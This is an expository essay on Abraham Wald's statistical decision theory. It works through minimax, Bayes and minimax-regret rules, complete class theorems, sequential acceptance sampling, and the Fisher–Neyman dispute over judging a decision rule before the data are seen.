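# Wald's Statistical Decision Theory and Commitment to a Decision Rule Before Seeing the Data

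## How Wald judges a decision rule before the data are seen

Statistical decision theory is the part of statistics that uses data to choose between actions. Someone has to decide whether to license a vaccine, repair a bridge or recommend a therapy without knowing all the facts that determine the consequences, and a sample usually gives only partial information about them. Abraham Wald (1902–1950), a mathematician who fled Austria in 1938 and worked at Columbia University in New York until his death, gave the theory its general form. He proposed that the planner choose, before any data arrive, a rule that assigns an action to every possible data set, and judge the rule by its average performance over all those data sets.

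Critics have long objected that the merit of an action should not depend on what the planner would have done with samples that never appeared, since only one data set has occurred by the time she acts. If nothing binds her to the rule, she can wait to see the data and then decide.

The two procedures lead to the same action for a planner who can put a single probability distribution on the unknown facts, but they can lead to different actions for a planner who cannot or will not do so.

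### States, actions, losses and rules

A small invented example introduces the terms. A town's water authority must decide whether to leave a well open or close it and bring in water by tanker. The well is either safe or unsafe. Closing it brings a loss of 5 units in either case. Leaving it open brings a loss of 20 units, from illness, if the well is unsafe, and no loss if it is safe. Before deciding, the authority will receive the result of one laboratory test, which comes out positive with probability 0.8 if the well is unsafe and 0.1 if it is safe.

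A *state*, written θ, is one full description of the unknown facts that determine both the data and the consequences of each action. Here the two states are safe and unsafe. The *loss* L(θ,a) is the harm done by action a in state θ. The data Y follow a probability distribution P_θ that depends on the state, so they carry information about it. A *decision rule* δ is a function that assigns an action to every possible data set. Wald called it a statistical decision function. With two test results and two actions there are four such rules, including the unreasonable one of closing the well only when the test is negative.

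Wald scored a rule by its *risk*, the expected loss in a given state, averaged over the samples that state could produce:

R(θ,δ) = E_θ[L(θ,δ(Y))]

One rule is to close the well only after a positive test. If the well is safe, the authority closes it by mistake with probability 0.1, so the risk is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. If the well is unsafe, the authority closes it with probability 0.8 and leaves it open with probability 0.2, so the risk is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8. The table shows the risk and expected *regret* of all four rules. The regret of an action is its loss minus the loss of the best action in that state. The lowest possible loss is 0 when the well is safe and 5 when it is unsafe, so expected regret differs from risk only when the well is unsafe.

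| Rule | Risk if safe | Risk if unsafe | Expected regret if safe | Expected regret if unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always leave open | 0 | 20 | 0 | 15 |
| Close only after a positive test | 0.5 | 8 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Close only after a negative test | 4.5 | 17 | 4.5 | 12 |
| Always close | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The averaging in this definition, which has caused much confusion, does not require a long series of identical wells. Brown (2000), in *An Essay on Statistical Decision Theory*, stresses that the statistician calculates as if the state had one fixed value, then repeats the calculation for every other value, so the resulting guarantee holds whichever state is true. He cites a 1934 article in which Clopper and Pearson tested their 95 per cent confidence intervals for a proportion when the proportion itself varied among 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3 with unequal probabilities. The intervals contained the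 true value 96.76 per cent of the time, which met the guaranteed 95 per cent, and the guarantee did not depend on knowing those probabilities.

Manski (2019) points out in *Econometrics for Decision Making* that Wald's definition of a decision rule includes every mapping from data to action, even those that draw no inference about the state. "Always close," for example, counts as a decision rule.

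### Choosing among risk functions

A rule has one risk for each state, and the authority does not know the state, but it can still compare some rules. One rule *dominates* another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. Closing only after a positive test, with risks of 0.5 and 8, dominates closing only after a negative test, with risks of 4.5 and 17. A rule that no other rule dominates is *admissible*. Almost everyone who writes on the subject accepts that a planner should discard the inadmissible rules, but in most problems many rules remain. The three remaining rules in the table are all admissible because, for any two of them, each has the lower risk in one of the states.

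To get further the planner needs a criterion that turns a list of risks into one number. Three have dominated the literature.

- A *Bayes rule* minimises average risk, Σ_θ π(θ)R(θ,δ), where the *prior* π gives each state a probability before the data.
- A *minimax rule* minimises the largest risk, max_θ R(θ,δ).
- A *minimax-regret rule* minimises the largest expected regret, max_θ [R(θ,δ) − min_a L(θ,a)].

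Suppose the authority gives the well a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe. The average risk is then 2 for always leaving it open, 5 for always closing it, and 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.25 for closing it only after a positive test. Closing only after a positive test is the Bayes rule because it has the lowest average risk.

The minimax rule is to always close the well. When the well is unsafe, even the right action brings a loss of 5, so no rule can have a risk below 5, and any rule that sometimes leaves the well open has a higher risk. The authority therefore ignores the result of the test it paid for. It would also ignore a far better test, as long as that test sometimes missed an unsafe well. The statistician Leonard Savage raised this sort of difficulty in 1951, noting that in some problems no amount of evidence would change a minimax planner's decision. He proposed applying minimax to regret,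 which is the loss minus the part that nobody could have avoided.

Judging the rules by regret changes the result. Of the four rules in the table, closing the well only after a positive test has the smallest maximum expected regret, 3. The authority can do better by *randomising*. *Abraham Wald* (Schneeweiss, 2005) sets out Wald's general definition, in which a rule assigns a probability to each action for each possible data set. Choosing one action with certainty is a special case. Suppose the authority closes the well after every positive test, and with probability 1/3 after a negative one. Expected regret then rises to 0.5 + 0.9 × (1/3) × 5 = 2 if the well is safe, and falls to 0.2 × (2/3) × 15 = 2 if it is unsafe. The maximum is now 2, and no rule has a lower one. Without a test, the lowest maximum the authority could guarantee would be 3.75, by closing the well with probability 3/4,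 so the test is worth having by this criterion.

Most people will find it odd to close a well on the roll of a die. Wald investigated when a planner can do without the die. Schneeweiss mentions one such case, in which there are finitely many states and actions and the data vary continuously. A continuous measurement can replace the die because the planner can shift the cut-off to change the probability of each action by as little as they like.

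### From hypothesis tests to a general theory

Before Wald, Neyman and Pearson had already judged statistical procedures by their long-run behaviour. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), they gave up on showing by probability alone that a particular hypothesis is true or false, and looked instead for rules of behaviour such that "in the long run of experience, we shall not be too often wrong." Such a rule rejects the hypothesis when the data fall in a certain region and otherwise accepts it or leaves it in doubt. A statistician who follows it may reject a true hypothesis (a Type I error, in later language) or accept a false one (Type II). Neyman and Pearson compared this to Laplace's question of how many votes should be needed to convict a prisoner. Whether it is worse to condemn the innocent or to release the guilty depends, they wrote, on the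 punishment and on the danger from released criminals. Mathematics can be used to control both errors, but they left the balance between them to the investigator.

Hypothesis testing is a special case of Wald's framework. The actions are "reject" and "do not reject", and the loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. In a state where the hypothesis is true, the risk of a test is the probability of rejecting the hypothesis, and the largest such probability is the *size* of the test. In a state where the hypothesis is false, the risk is the probability of failing to reject it, which is one minus the *power*. "Close only after a positive test" is a test of the hypothesis that the well is safe, with size 0.1 and power 0.8, so its risk under zero-one loss is 0.1 if the well is safe and 0.2 if it is not.

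Wald's theory expresses the balance that Neyman and Pearson left open as a pair of weights on the two errors. Armstrong, Kitagawa and Tetenov (2025) show in *Statistical Decision Theory and Empirical Practice* that a researcher who designs a study for a size of 5 per cent and a power of 80 per cent, as is common, acts as if a false rejection were four times as bad as a missed effect. They also note that in testing and ordinary estimation the best action in every state has zero loss, so minimax and minimax regret coincide. The two criteria differ only where some harm is unavoidable, as with an unsafe well.

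Wald published the core of the theory in a 1939 paper that treated estimation and testing as one problem. According to Schneeweiss, the paper already contained loss, risk, Bayes and minimax solutions and admissibility, though not always under those names. The International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences' *Abraham Wald* (2008) adds the least favourable prior to this list, and records some disagreement over how much the minimax principle owed to John von Neumann's 1928 work on games. War work interrupted the project. Wald returned to minimax rules in 1945 and to complete classes of rules in 1947, and then rebuilt the theory on weaker assumptions. The earlier assumptions had excluded some textbook problems. Wald observed in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1949) that they required the loss to vary continuously with the state, which rules out zero-one loss for a test of whether a normal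 mean is exactly zero. His book of the same title followed in 1950, the year he died in an air crash in India.

R. A. Fisher, whose work on significance tests came before Neyman and Pearson's, rejected the idea of treating scientific inference as a rule of behaviour.

### The game against Nature

Minimax rules are hard to find directly because the search covers every rule and, for each rule, every state. To get around this, Wald treated the decision as a game between the statistician and an imaginary opponent called Nature. The statistician picks a rule δ to minimise the risk R(θ,δ), and Nature picks a state θ to maximise it. Both may randomise. A randomised choice by Nature is a probability distribution over states, or a prior.

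Treating Nature as an opponent is a way to compute the worst case, and a theorem justifies it. Under conditions that Wald spelled out, the smallest maximum risk the statistician can guarantee equals the largest average risk Nature can force on her by choosing a prior, when she answers with the best possible rule for that prior. The prior that produces this largest risk is called the *least favourable prior*, and a minimax rule is a best rule against it. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Statistical game*, Nature's side of the problem is often easier to solve, and its solution helps to find the statistician's rule.

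In the well example, suppose the game is about regret and Nature makes the well unsafe with probability p. The average regret of closing after a positive test is 0.5(1 − p) + 3p, which rises with p, and that of always closing is 5(1 − p), which falls. Both equal 2 at p = 0.6. At any other p the authority has a reply with an average regret below 2, so 0.6 is Nature's best choice. At p = 0.6 the two rules and every mixture of them are best replies, but not all of them minimize the maximum regret. "Always close", for example, has a regret of 5 when the well is safe. The minimax-regret rule is the mixture that always closes after a positive test and closes one time in three after a negative one. Its regret is 2 in both states, so Nature cannot increase it by changing p.

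The least favourable prior depends on the sizes of the losses and on whether the game uses loss or regret. Neither has any bearing on the well's condition, so the prior is not a cautious opinion about the well. If the loss from leaving an unsafe well open rises from 20 to 50, the least favourable probability of an unsafe well in the regret game drops from 0.6 to 1/3. If the game uses loss instead of regret, with the original values, every probability from 0.6 to 1 is least favourable.

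A standard estimation problem shows this more clearly. A statistician wants to estimate the chance θ that a coin lands heads, and her loss is the squared error. After 100 tosses with X heads, the minimax estimate is (X + 5)/110, as though she had seen ten extra tosses, five of them heads. This is the Bayes estimate under the least favourable prior, which is centred on a fair coin. If she plans 10,000 tosses, the minimax estimate adds 100 imaginary tosses, 50 of them heads, and the least favourable prior is much more concentrated around a fair coin. Planning more tosses would not make her more confident that the coin is fair, so this prior does not represent her opinion of the coin.

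Those extra tosses give her estimate a constant risk of about 0.0021, whatever the coin's chance of landing heads. The plain proportion X/100 has a risk of 0.0025 for a fair coin but only 0.0009 for one that lands heads a tenth of the time, and it has a lower risk than the minimax estimate whenever θ is outside the range from about 0.29 to 0.71. Many statisticians would therefore choose the plain proportion. Brown, who is sympathetic to the minimax idea, concedes that taking it literally can be unhealthily conservative. For instance, a minimax procedure for estimating an unknown curve guards against extremely wiggly shapes that nobody expects to meet.

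### The complete class theorem

Bayes rules, which the last section used to find minimax rules, have a broader role in Wald's complete class theorem. A class of rules is *complete* if every rule outside it is dominated by a rule inside it. It is *essentially complete* if, for every rule outside it, some rule inside does at least as well in every state. A planner therefore loses nothing by searching only an essentially complete class. Wald proved that, under suitable conditions, the Bayes rules form such a class.

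The reason is geometrical and can be drawn when there are two states. Each rule is a point, with its risk if the well is safe on the horizontal axis and its risk if the well is unsafe on the vertical. The four rules in the table are the corners of a parallelogram, and the randomised rules fill the inside. The admissible rules lie on the lower left edge, which runs from (0, 20) to (0.5, 8) and on to (5, 5). For a given prior, all points with the same average risk lie on a straight line, and the prior fixes its slope. If the line moves in from the lower left, the point where it first touches the parallelogram is a Bayes rule. Because the parallelogram is convex, every point on the lower left edge is a point of first contact for some prior, and is therefore a Bayes rule for that prior. *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) sets out the same argument for the general case, in which the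 figure has one dimension for each state.

With infinitely many states, the theory needs topological conditions. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) recounts that Wald's early proofs required a compact set of parameter values (closed and bounded, roughly) and a strong form of continuity. Even the set of all normal distributions with variance one is too large to be compact. Wald relaxed these conditions in 1949, and Lucien Le Cam went further. *Towards Machine Wald* (2015) describes how Le Cam replaced the requirement of a bounded loss with lower semicontinuity, which forbids the loss to jump upwards at a limit point. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) gives the modern result that every admissible rule is a Bayes rule or a limit of Bayes rules, given compactness, lower semicontinuity and a risk set that includes its boundary. The limits are needed for cases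 such as estimating a normal mean by a single observation Y, which is admissible under squared error although no proper prior yields it. As the prior spreads out more widely, the Bayes estimate approaches Y without reaching it.

A partial converse holds when there are finitely many states. If a prior gives each state a positive probability, its Bayes rule is admissible, since any rule that dominated it would have a lower average risk.

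The theorem does not single out a prior. Closing the well after a positive test is the Bayes rule for every prior probability of an unsafe well between 0.04 and 0.6, so a planner who follows the rule reveals very little about her opinions, and she need not have any. Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, shows that someone who decides by Wald's method, including by minimax, always chooses as if she maximised expected utility under some prior, even where her preferences do not agree with expected utility. This does not settle whether she has reason to hold a prior that fits her choices and to update it when the data come in.

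### With one prior, the average splits

Now suppose the planner does have a prior and means it. *Ex ante evaluation* judges a whole decision rule before the data. *Conditional evaluation* judges an action after the data, given those data alone. To see how they compare, write the average risk in full, as a sum over states and over data sets y:

Σ_θ π(θ) Σ_y P_θ(y) L(θ,δ(y))

By Bayes' theorem, π(θ)P_θ(y) equals m(y)π(θ|y), where m(y) is the overall probability of seeing y and π(θ|y) is the *posterior*, the probability of θ once y has appeared. Substitute this and change the order of summation:

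Σ_y m(y) [ Σ_θ π(θ|y) L(θ,δ(y)) ]

The sum now has one term for each data set, and δ(y), the action planned for y, appears only in the term for y. The planner can therefore minimise the sum by minimising each term separately. The term for y is smallest when δ(y) has the lowest expected loss under the posterior, which is the action she would choose if she decided after seeing y.

For the authority with a 10 per cent prior, a positive test has probability 0.17 and a negative test 0.83. An unsafe well and a positive test occur together with probability 0.08, so the positive result contributes 0.17 × 5 = 0.85 to the average risk if the authority then closes the well and 0.08 × 20 = 1.6 if it leaves the well open. The negative result contributes 0.83 × 5 = 4.15 if the authority closes the well and 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 if it does not. Closing after a positive test and leaving the well open after a negative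 one therefore gives the smallest total, 0.85 + 0.4 = 1.25, the figure found earlier by comparing whole rules. The same rule can be found without Wald's theory by updating the prior after the test and choosing the action with the smaller expected loss. After a positive test the probability of an unsafe well is 8/17, or about 47 per cent, and leaving it open has an expected loss of 9.4, compared with 5 for closing. After a negative test the probability is about 2.4 per cent, and the expected loss from leaving it open falls to about 0.5, while the loss from closing is still 5.

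Manski (2019), in *Statistical Inference for Statistical Decisions*, calls this a famous finding but notes that it requires the planner to be free to choose any rule. If a law let the authority close the well after only one of the two possible results, its choice for one result would limit its choice for the other, and it could no longer settle each term separately.

Where the condition holds, the planner's rule has *dynamic consistency*: the action planned beforehand for some data is still the best in her eyes when those data arrive. She has no use for *commitment*, an arrangement that makes her carry out the rule whatever the data turn out to be. (Data sets to which her prior gives probability zero are an exception, since the average puts no weight on what she plans for them.)

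### Without a prior, the maximum does not split

The minimax criteria contain a similar sum, but with a maximum over states in front of it:

max_θ Σ_y P_θ(y) L(θ,δ(y))

Here the same state must apply to every data set in the sum. If the planner handles each data set separately, she allows a different worst state for each. The sum of those separate maxima is generally larger than the maximum of the sum, and minimising one does not necessarily minimise the other.

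In the well example, suppose the authority minimizes the maximum, over the two states, of the expected regret from negative tests alone. It then closes the well with probability 0.4 after a negative test, and this part of the regret is 1.8 in both states. Doing the same for positive tests gives a closing probability of 0.96 and a regret of 0.48. The total is 2.28, which is worse than the 2 that the authority can guarantee by planning the two responses jointly.

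Under joint planning, what the authority should do after a negative test depends on what it would have done after a positive one. Wald's critics find this hard to accept. The minimax-regret rule closes the well one time in three after a negative test. Now suppose the authority learns that the mayor would block any closure after a positive test. If the well is unsafe, regret is then at least 12, and the authority can hold the maximum at 12 only by closing the well after every negative test. The minimax-regret response to a negative test therefore changes because of what would have followed a positive test, even though that result did not occur. An authority with a 10 per cent prior would leave the well open after a negative test in either case.

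Waiting for the data and then taking the worst case over the states that remain possible avoids looking across unrealised data sets, but it fails badly because it makes no use of the test result. A negative test is less likely if the well is unsafe, but it is not impossible. Both states therefore remain possible, and a worst-case criterion ignores the fact that one has become less likely. The worst loss is still 20 for leaving the well open and 5 for closing it. To minimise its maximum regret, the authority would close the well with probability 3/4 whether the test was positive or negative, and its maximum regret would be 3.75. Both figures are the same as they would be with no test.

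More data would not improve the worst case, because an unsafe well is still strictly possible after a thousand negative tests. Manski observes more generally that sample data do not shrink the set of possible states, whereas the unlimited data that economists imagine when they ask what is knowable in principle can. Data rule out a state only if that state could not have produced them.

Representing ignorance by the set of all priors has the same result. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, show that if the observed data have positive probability in every state and the planner updates each prior by Bayes' theorem, the resulting set of posteriors is again the set of all distributions. In the well example, a prior probability of 9/11 that the well is unsafe becomes one half after a negative test, and every other posterior probability likewise comes from some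 prior. Updating changes individual probabilities but leaves the set as a whole unchanged, so the planner learns nothing from the test. Narrower sets of priors do let the planner learn, but they create other difficulties.

A planner without a prior therefore has a reason, which a Bayesian lacks, to evaluate decision rules before seeing the data. She can see then that a rule that responds to the test result has a lower maximum regret than any rule that ignores it, but once she has the result, the same worst-case attitude gives her no reason to respond to it.

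Lim and Park offer one way to supply the missing reason. They prove that a minimax or minimax-regret rule always agrees with what a Bayesian would do after seeing the data if she had started from the least favourable prior. For the regret problem that prior was 0.6. A negative test lowers it to exactly 0.25, where leaving the well open has an expected loss of 0.25 × 20 = 5, the same as closing it. A Bayesian with this posterior would therefore not object to closing the well one time in three, but she would not object to leaving it open every time either. The prior was also derived from the losses and the accuracy of the test, without any evidence about the well. Lim and Park accept that the updated prior need not describe what the planner believes, and suggest asking, case by case, whether it would be reasonable to act on it.

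Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, consider the ex ante view appropriate when someone must fix a procedure in advance, as the designer of an algorithm does. When nobody has to, they call the view controversial and grant that it seems sensible to see the data before deciding. If a regulation obliges the water authority to publish its rule and stick to it, then the authority is choosing a rule, and Wald's way of scoring rules fits that choice. If there is no such regulation and the authority already has the negative result, the question is whether its earlier plan to close the well one time in three still gives it any reason to roll the die.

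## Inspecting lots from a factory

The water authority had to decide about only one well, but a buyer who takes deliveries from a factory has to decide about every lot that arrives. An inspector examines some of the items, and the buyer accepts the lot or sends it back. Engineers call this *acceptance sampling*. Testing a round of ammunition destroys it, so a buyer of ammunition has to judge each lot from a sample and tolerate some defective rounds in the lots she accepts.

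A buyer who inspects lots from a factory has ordinary business reasons to fix her rule in advance. Several inspectors can then apply it in the same way, and the supplier knows before shipping what counts as a failure. She also receives so many lots that the average loss, which Wald calls risk, is about what she will lose per lot. Wald's way of scoring rules should therefore suit her case at least as well as any other.

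### Wald's sequential test

The encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis* describes Dodge and Romig's 1929 work on *double sampling* as an important precursor. In this scheme, the inspector draws a second sample only if the first is inconclusive. Bartky extended the scheme to many stages in 1943, while Wald was developing the general theory.

Wald came to the problem through weapons testing. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) retells the story from the recollections of W. Allen Wallis, who directed the Statistical Research Group at Columbia, a wartime team that included Wald, Savage and the economist Milton Friedman. Trials of new ordnance took thousands of rounds, and an officer told Wallis that an experienced observer could often see much sooner that a design was far better or far worse than hoped. Wallis and Friedman realized that a test might do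 slightly worse than the standard one at the full sample size but more than make up for it by often stopping early. They took the idea to Wald, who was unenthusiastic. He phoned the next day to say the idea made sense, but he expected such tests to be less powerful than the existing ones. The day after that, he phoned again to say that such tests existed, that they were more powerful, and that he could explain how to construct them.

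Suppose 10 per cent of the items in a good lot are defective, and 40 per cent of those in a bad one. The inspector examines one item at a time and tracks the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the results so far if the lot is bad, divided by their probability if it is good. The ratio starts at 1. A defective item multiplies it by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and a sound item multiplies it by 0.6/0.9 = 2/3. The inspector rejects the lot if the ratio reaches an upper bound A, accepts it if the ratio falls to a lower bound B, and otherwise takes another item.

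The buyer sets the bounds by choosing two error probabilities, α for rejecting a good lot and β for accepting a bad one. Every sample that ends in rejection is at least A times as probable from a bad lot as from a good one. Adding up over all such samples gives 1 − β ≥ Aα, and the same argument at the lower bound gives β ≤ B(1 − α). Wald treated both as equalities and set A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α). An inspector can calculate these without a table of the ratio's distribution. In *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945), Wald left the investigator to decide how much risk of each error to tolerate.

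With α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, A is 18 and B is about 0.105. The inspector accepts a lot if the first six items are all sound, which brings the ratio down to 0.088, and rejects it if three of the first six are defective. One early defect raises the number of sound items needed for acceptance from six to nine. Because the ratio moves in jumps and usually overshoots a bound, the true error probabilities are a little lower than planned, about 0.03 and 0.09. The inspector examines just under ten items on average, whether the lot is good or bad. A test with a fixed sample size needs 18 items to keep its error probabilities within α and β.

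The sequential test occasionally runs past 18 items, but Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with error probabilities as low as these can have a smaller expected number of observations in either state. The theorem covers a choice between two exact possibilities, such as 10 and 40 per cent defective. A lot with 20 per cent defective fits neither and can take longer to inspect.

Fisher complained in 1955 that Wald's 1950 book barely covered the design of experiments. In *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher* (1956), Neyman answered that Wald had studied a different part of the subject, namely how to plan a sequence of experiments in which each result determines whether and how to continue. He compared Fisher's work to tactics and Wald's to strategy. A sequential test is a decision rule in Wald's full sense because it fixes both when to stop sampling and which action to take.

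### Two items from each lot

The conflict between judging the whole rule and judging the action is clearest when data are scarce. Suppose the inspector examines only two items from each large lot. A good lot yields no defects with probability 0.81, one with probability 0.18 and two with probability 0.01. For a bad lot, the probabilities are 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16. The buyer loses 1 unit by rejecting a good lot and 2 by accepting a bad one. This ordering agrees with *The Problem of Testing for the Fraction of Defectives*, where wrongly rejecting a reliable product is generally the less serious error. Correct decisions carry no loss, so risk equals expected regret.

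| Rule | Risk, good lot | Risk, bad lot | Average risk if 10% of lots are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 0 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Reject only after two defects | 0.01 | 1.68 | 0.18 |
| Reject after any defect, accept after none | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Reject after any defect, accept with probability 0.65 after none | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Accept with probability 1/3 whatever the sample | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
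| Always reject | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |

The fourth row is the minimax rule. Suppose the buyer rejects after any defect and accepts with probability a after a clean sample. Her risk is 1 − 0.81a for a good lot and 2 × 0.36a = 0.72a for a bad one. As a rises, the first risk falls and the second grows, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. This happens at a = 1/1.53, or about 0.65, where both are 0.47.

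The least favourable prior, under which 9 lots in 17 (about 53 per cent) are bad, confirms that no rule does better. After a clean sample, the probability of a bad lot would be 1/3, and accepting and rejecting would have the same expected loss of 2/3. The probability would be 3/4 after one defect and about 95 per cent after two, so the buyer should reject in both cases. Acting on these probabilities gives an average risk of 8/17, or 0.47. No rule can have a lower average risk under this prior, so none can keep its risk below 0.47 in both states.

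Suppose a buyer waits for the sample and then guards against the worst state that is still possible. As with the well, the data rule out neither state, so she ignores them. If she accepts with probability b, her expected loss is 1 − b for a good lot and 2b for a bad one. The larger of the two is smallest at b = 1/3, so she accepts one lot in three whatever the inspector finds, even when both items are defective. Her risk is 0.67.

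Over 1,000 lots, the minimax buyer can expect to lose about 471 units and the buyer who waits about 667. Neither expected total depends on the mix of good and bad lots, and chance would rarely move either total by more than about 60. The buyer who waits could not defend each decision as reasonable given its sample, because she has thrown all the samples away.

A defender of conditional evaluation can fairly answer that the buyer went wrong by doing without probabilities, not by waiting for the data. But if she adopts the least favourable prior, accepting and rejecting have the same expected loss after a clean sample, as the water authority's options did after a negative test. If she then always accepts, her risk from a bad lot rises from 0.47 to 0.72.

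### A buyer who expects good lots

Suppose instead that the buyer thinks only 10 per cent of the supplier's lots are bad. After a clean sample, the probability that the lot is bad is 0.036/0.765, or 4.7 per cent. The expected loss is 0.09 if she accepts and 0.95 if she rejects, so she accepts every lot with a clean sample. Under the minimax rule she would reject about a third of them. She also accepts a lot after one defect, when the probability that it is bad is 23 per cent and the expected losses are 0.46 for accepting and 0.77 for rejecting. She rejects only after two defects, and her average risk is 0.18, compared with 0.47 under the minimax rule.

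If she is right that 10 per cent of lots are bad, she will do better in the long run than a buyer who follows the minimax rule. Of 1,000 lots, about 765 would give clean samples. The minimax buyer would reject about 265 of these, and roughly 252 of the 265 would be good. That buyer would save 25 units by returning about a dozen bad lots and lose about 250 by returning the good ones. Real repetition therefore gives no general support to the minimax rule, because which rule does better depends on how many lots are bad. Rejecting only after two defects has a lower average loss than the minimax rule as long as fewer than about 28 per cent of lots are bad. If half were bad, its average loss would be almost twice that of the minimax rule.

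The buyer can soon use her own records to estimate the share of bad lots to within a few percentage points. A good lot produces 0.2 defects per sample on average and a bad one 0.8, so 1,000 lots will show about 260 defects if a tenth are bad and about 500 if half are. Wald's average has a literal meaning in the factory, but these records also remove much of the ignorance that made a buyer want a minimax rule.

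The buyer's records do not remove all uncertainty about the mix of lots, since a new supplier has no record and an old one can change. A supplier who notices that lots with one defect get through has a reason to ship worse lots, which would make the buyer's records out of date. Such a supplier is a real counterpart to Wald's imaginary opponent, so a rule whose average loss does not depend on the mix has some value. Neyman (1977) made a similarly modest claim for minimax, which he and Pearson had used in testing and which, he says, Wald named. He described it as a procedure for cases where errors bring the practitioner losses and he may want to limit the largest possible one. He denied ever having promoted it as a principle.

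Larger samples narrow the disagreement between the two rules. With 18 items, the minimax rule is to reject after five or more defects and, after exactly four, to reject with probability 0.83. The buyer with the 10 per cent prior also rejects after five or more, but accepts after four. The two can differ only when the inspector finds exactly four defects, which happens with about 7 per cent of good lots and 6 per cent of bad ones. The minimax rule's maximum risk drops to 0.086. Randomizing reduces it only a little, since always rejecting after four or more defects has a maximum risk of 0.098.

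Under the sequential test with bounds of 18 and 0.105, this buyer would agree with every verdict. A ratio of 18 raises her probability of a bad lot from 10 per cent to two thirds, above the one third at which rejecting becomes better, and a ratio of 0.105 lowers it to about 1 per cent. Any buyer whose prior lies between about 3 and 82 per cent would also agree, though she might have preferred to stop earlier or later. Committing to the rule in advance does such a buyer little harm when the inspector keeps collecting evidence until it is strong.

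### Fisher's objection

Fisher did not object to any of this in a factory, only to using the same logic in science. Rubin (2020), in *Repeated Sampling from the Same Population?*, quotes him as "casting no contempt on acceptance procedures" and adding that he was thankful for their precision whenever he travelled by air. In the summary of his 1955 paper, reprinted in Error Statistics' *R.A. Fisher* (2017), he blames misapprehension for the attempt to treat significance tests as acceptance procedures that lead to "decisions" in Wald's sense. He lists three phrases as sources of error: "repeated sampling from the same population", errors of the "second kind" and "inductive behavior".

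In Rubin's example, an inspector who tests 100 light bulbs from Batch 57 knows what it would mean to draw another 100 from the same batch. The batch exists, it has a boundary, and someone has specified how bright the bulbs must be. A scientist who has run one experiment has no such batch to draw from again. Suppose she compares the self-esteem of men and women among first-year psychology students at one university. Her population might be those students, all psychology students, or young people in general. It might also matter that her participants had just taken a course on women's place in society. Each description gives a different imaginary series of repetitions, and nothing in the experiment determines which one to use. Fisher argued that a 5 per cent error rate is a frequency in some such series, so a scientist who cannot say which series she means does not know what the 5 per cent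 refers to.

A decision that someone makes only once, such as the water authority's, has no real series of repetitions either.

Fisher also thought the factory model got the purpose of a test wrong. Lehmann (1993), in *The Fisher, Neyman-Pearson Theories of Testing Hypotheses*, describes Fisher's belief that statistics could supply a form of inductive reasoning from particular data to a general theory. Neyman saw no need for a special logic of induction. He thought investigators could use probability theory to deduce how often a procedure errs, and that rejecting a hypothesis or provisionally accepting it was a matter of behaviour. Fisher replied that the long-run error rate was "absurdly academic", because no scientist rejects hypotheses at one fixed level year after year. He said scientists consider each case in the light of the evidence and their own ideas.

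Pearson declined to defend Neyman, his old collaborator, on this point. According to Lehmann, he agreed with Fisher that a test in science is a means of learning, and remarked that inductive behaviour was "Professor Neyman's field rather than mine." Mayo (1992) argues that Pearson's view gives a better understanding of the tests than treating them as an accept-or-reject routine, and that it keeps their central feature, control of error probabilities.

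Neyman's first defence, in his 1956 note, was that scientists, including Fisher, also act on the results of tests. In fertiliser trials in the 1930s, Fisher and his colleague Frank Yates tested whether two treatments interacted, and if they found no significant interaction, they proceeded as if there were none. Some of these trials had three replicates or fewer. Neyman had shown in 1935 that in such small trials this practice could produce misleading results far more often than the significance level suggested. The example is a good one because Fisher and Yates were trying to learn about crops, not deciding whether to accept lots, yet the soundness of their method still depended directly on the chance of missing a real effect. It does not settle which set of repeated trials that chance refers to.

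### A long run of different problems

Two decades later, Neyman answered that question by saying that the series could consist of different experiments. He considered the sequence of all the tests that people carry out, in astronomy, highway traffic, radiation biology and so on, each with its own hypothesis, level α and power. Over the whole sequence, he wrote, the relative frequency of errors of the first kind will be close to the average of the levels, and the frequency of detecting false hypotheses will be close to the average power. He attributed the contrary opinion to unfamiliarity with the central limit theorem, and suggested that doubters invent a few hundred test problems and try them on a computer.

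The arithmetic is right, provided the average level is taken over the tests whose hypothesis is true. If investigators test 200 true hypotheses on independent data, half at the 1 per cent level and half at the 10 per cent level, the expected number of false rejections is 1 + 10 = 11. That is 5.5 per cent of 200, which matches the average level, and the actual number will usually lie between 5 and 17. But if they used the 10 per cent level for all the true hypotheses and the 1 per cent level for the false ones, the rate of false rejection would be 10 per cent, even if the average of all the levels was 5.5 per cent. Neyman's reply therefore refutes the claim that error rates mean nothing unless somebody repeats the same experiment, because the water authority's single test can belong to a series that includes other authorities' tests of bridges and vaccines.

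Rubin considers the reply irrelevant. He argues that if Tina's average level over her career is 0.005 and John's is 0.05, we learn that John has made more false rejections than Tina, but nothing about the error rate of any particular test. This seems too harsh, because Neyman kept a separate α for each test and used the average only to describe the error rate to expect across many tests.

Rubin's argument is stronger when he returns to Fisher's point about populations. Each α in Neyman's sequence comes from a model of one experiment, and the sum is right only if the models are. A scientist who has misdescribed her population has the wrong α, and combining it with other people's does not correct it. Rubin thinks this separates science from quality control altogether, since an inspector is sure of his population and a scientist, by definition, is not. But inspectors make assumptions too, so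 the difference is one of degree, though often a large one. A supplier may pack the best items on top, for example, and then a sample from the top layer is poor evidence about the lot.

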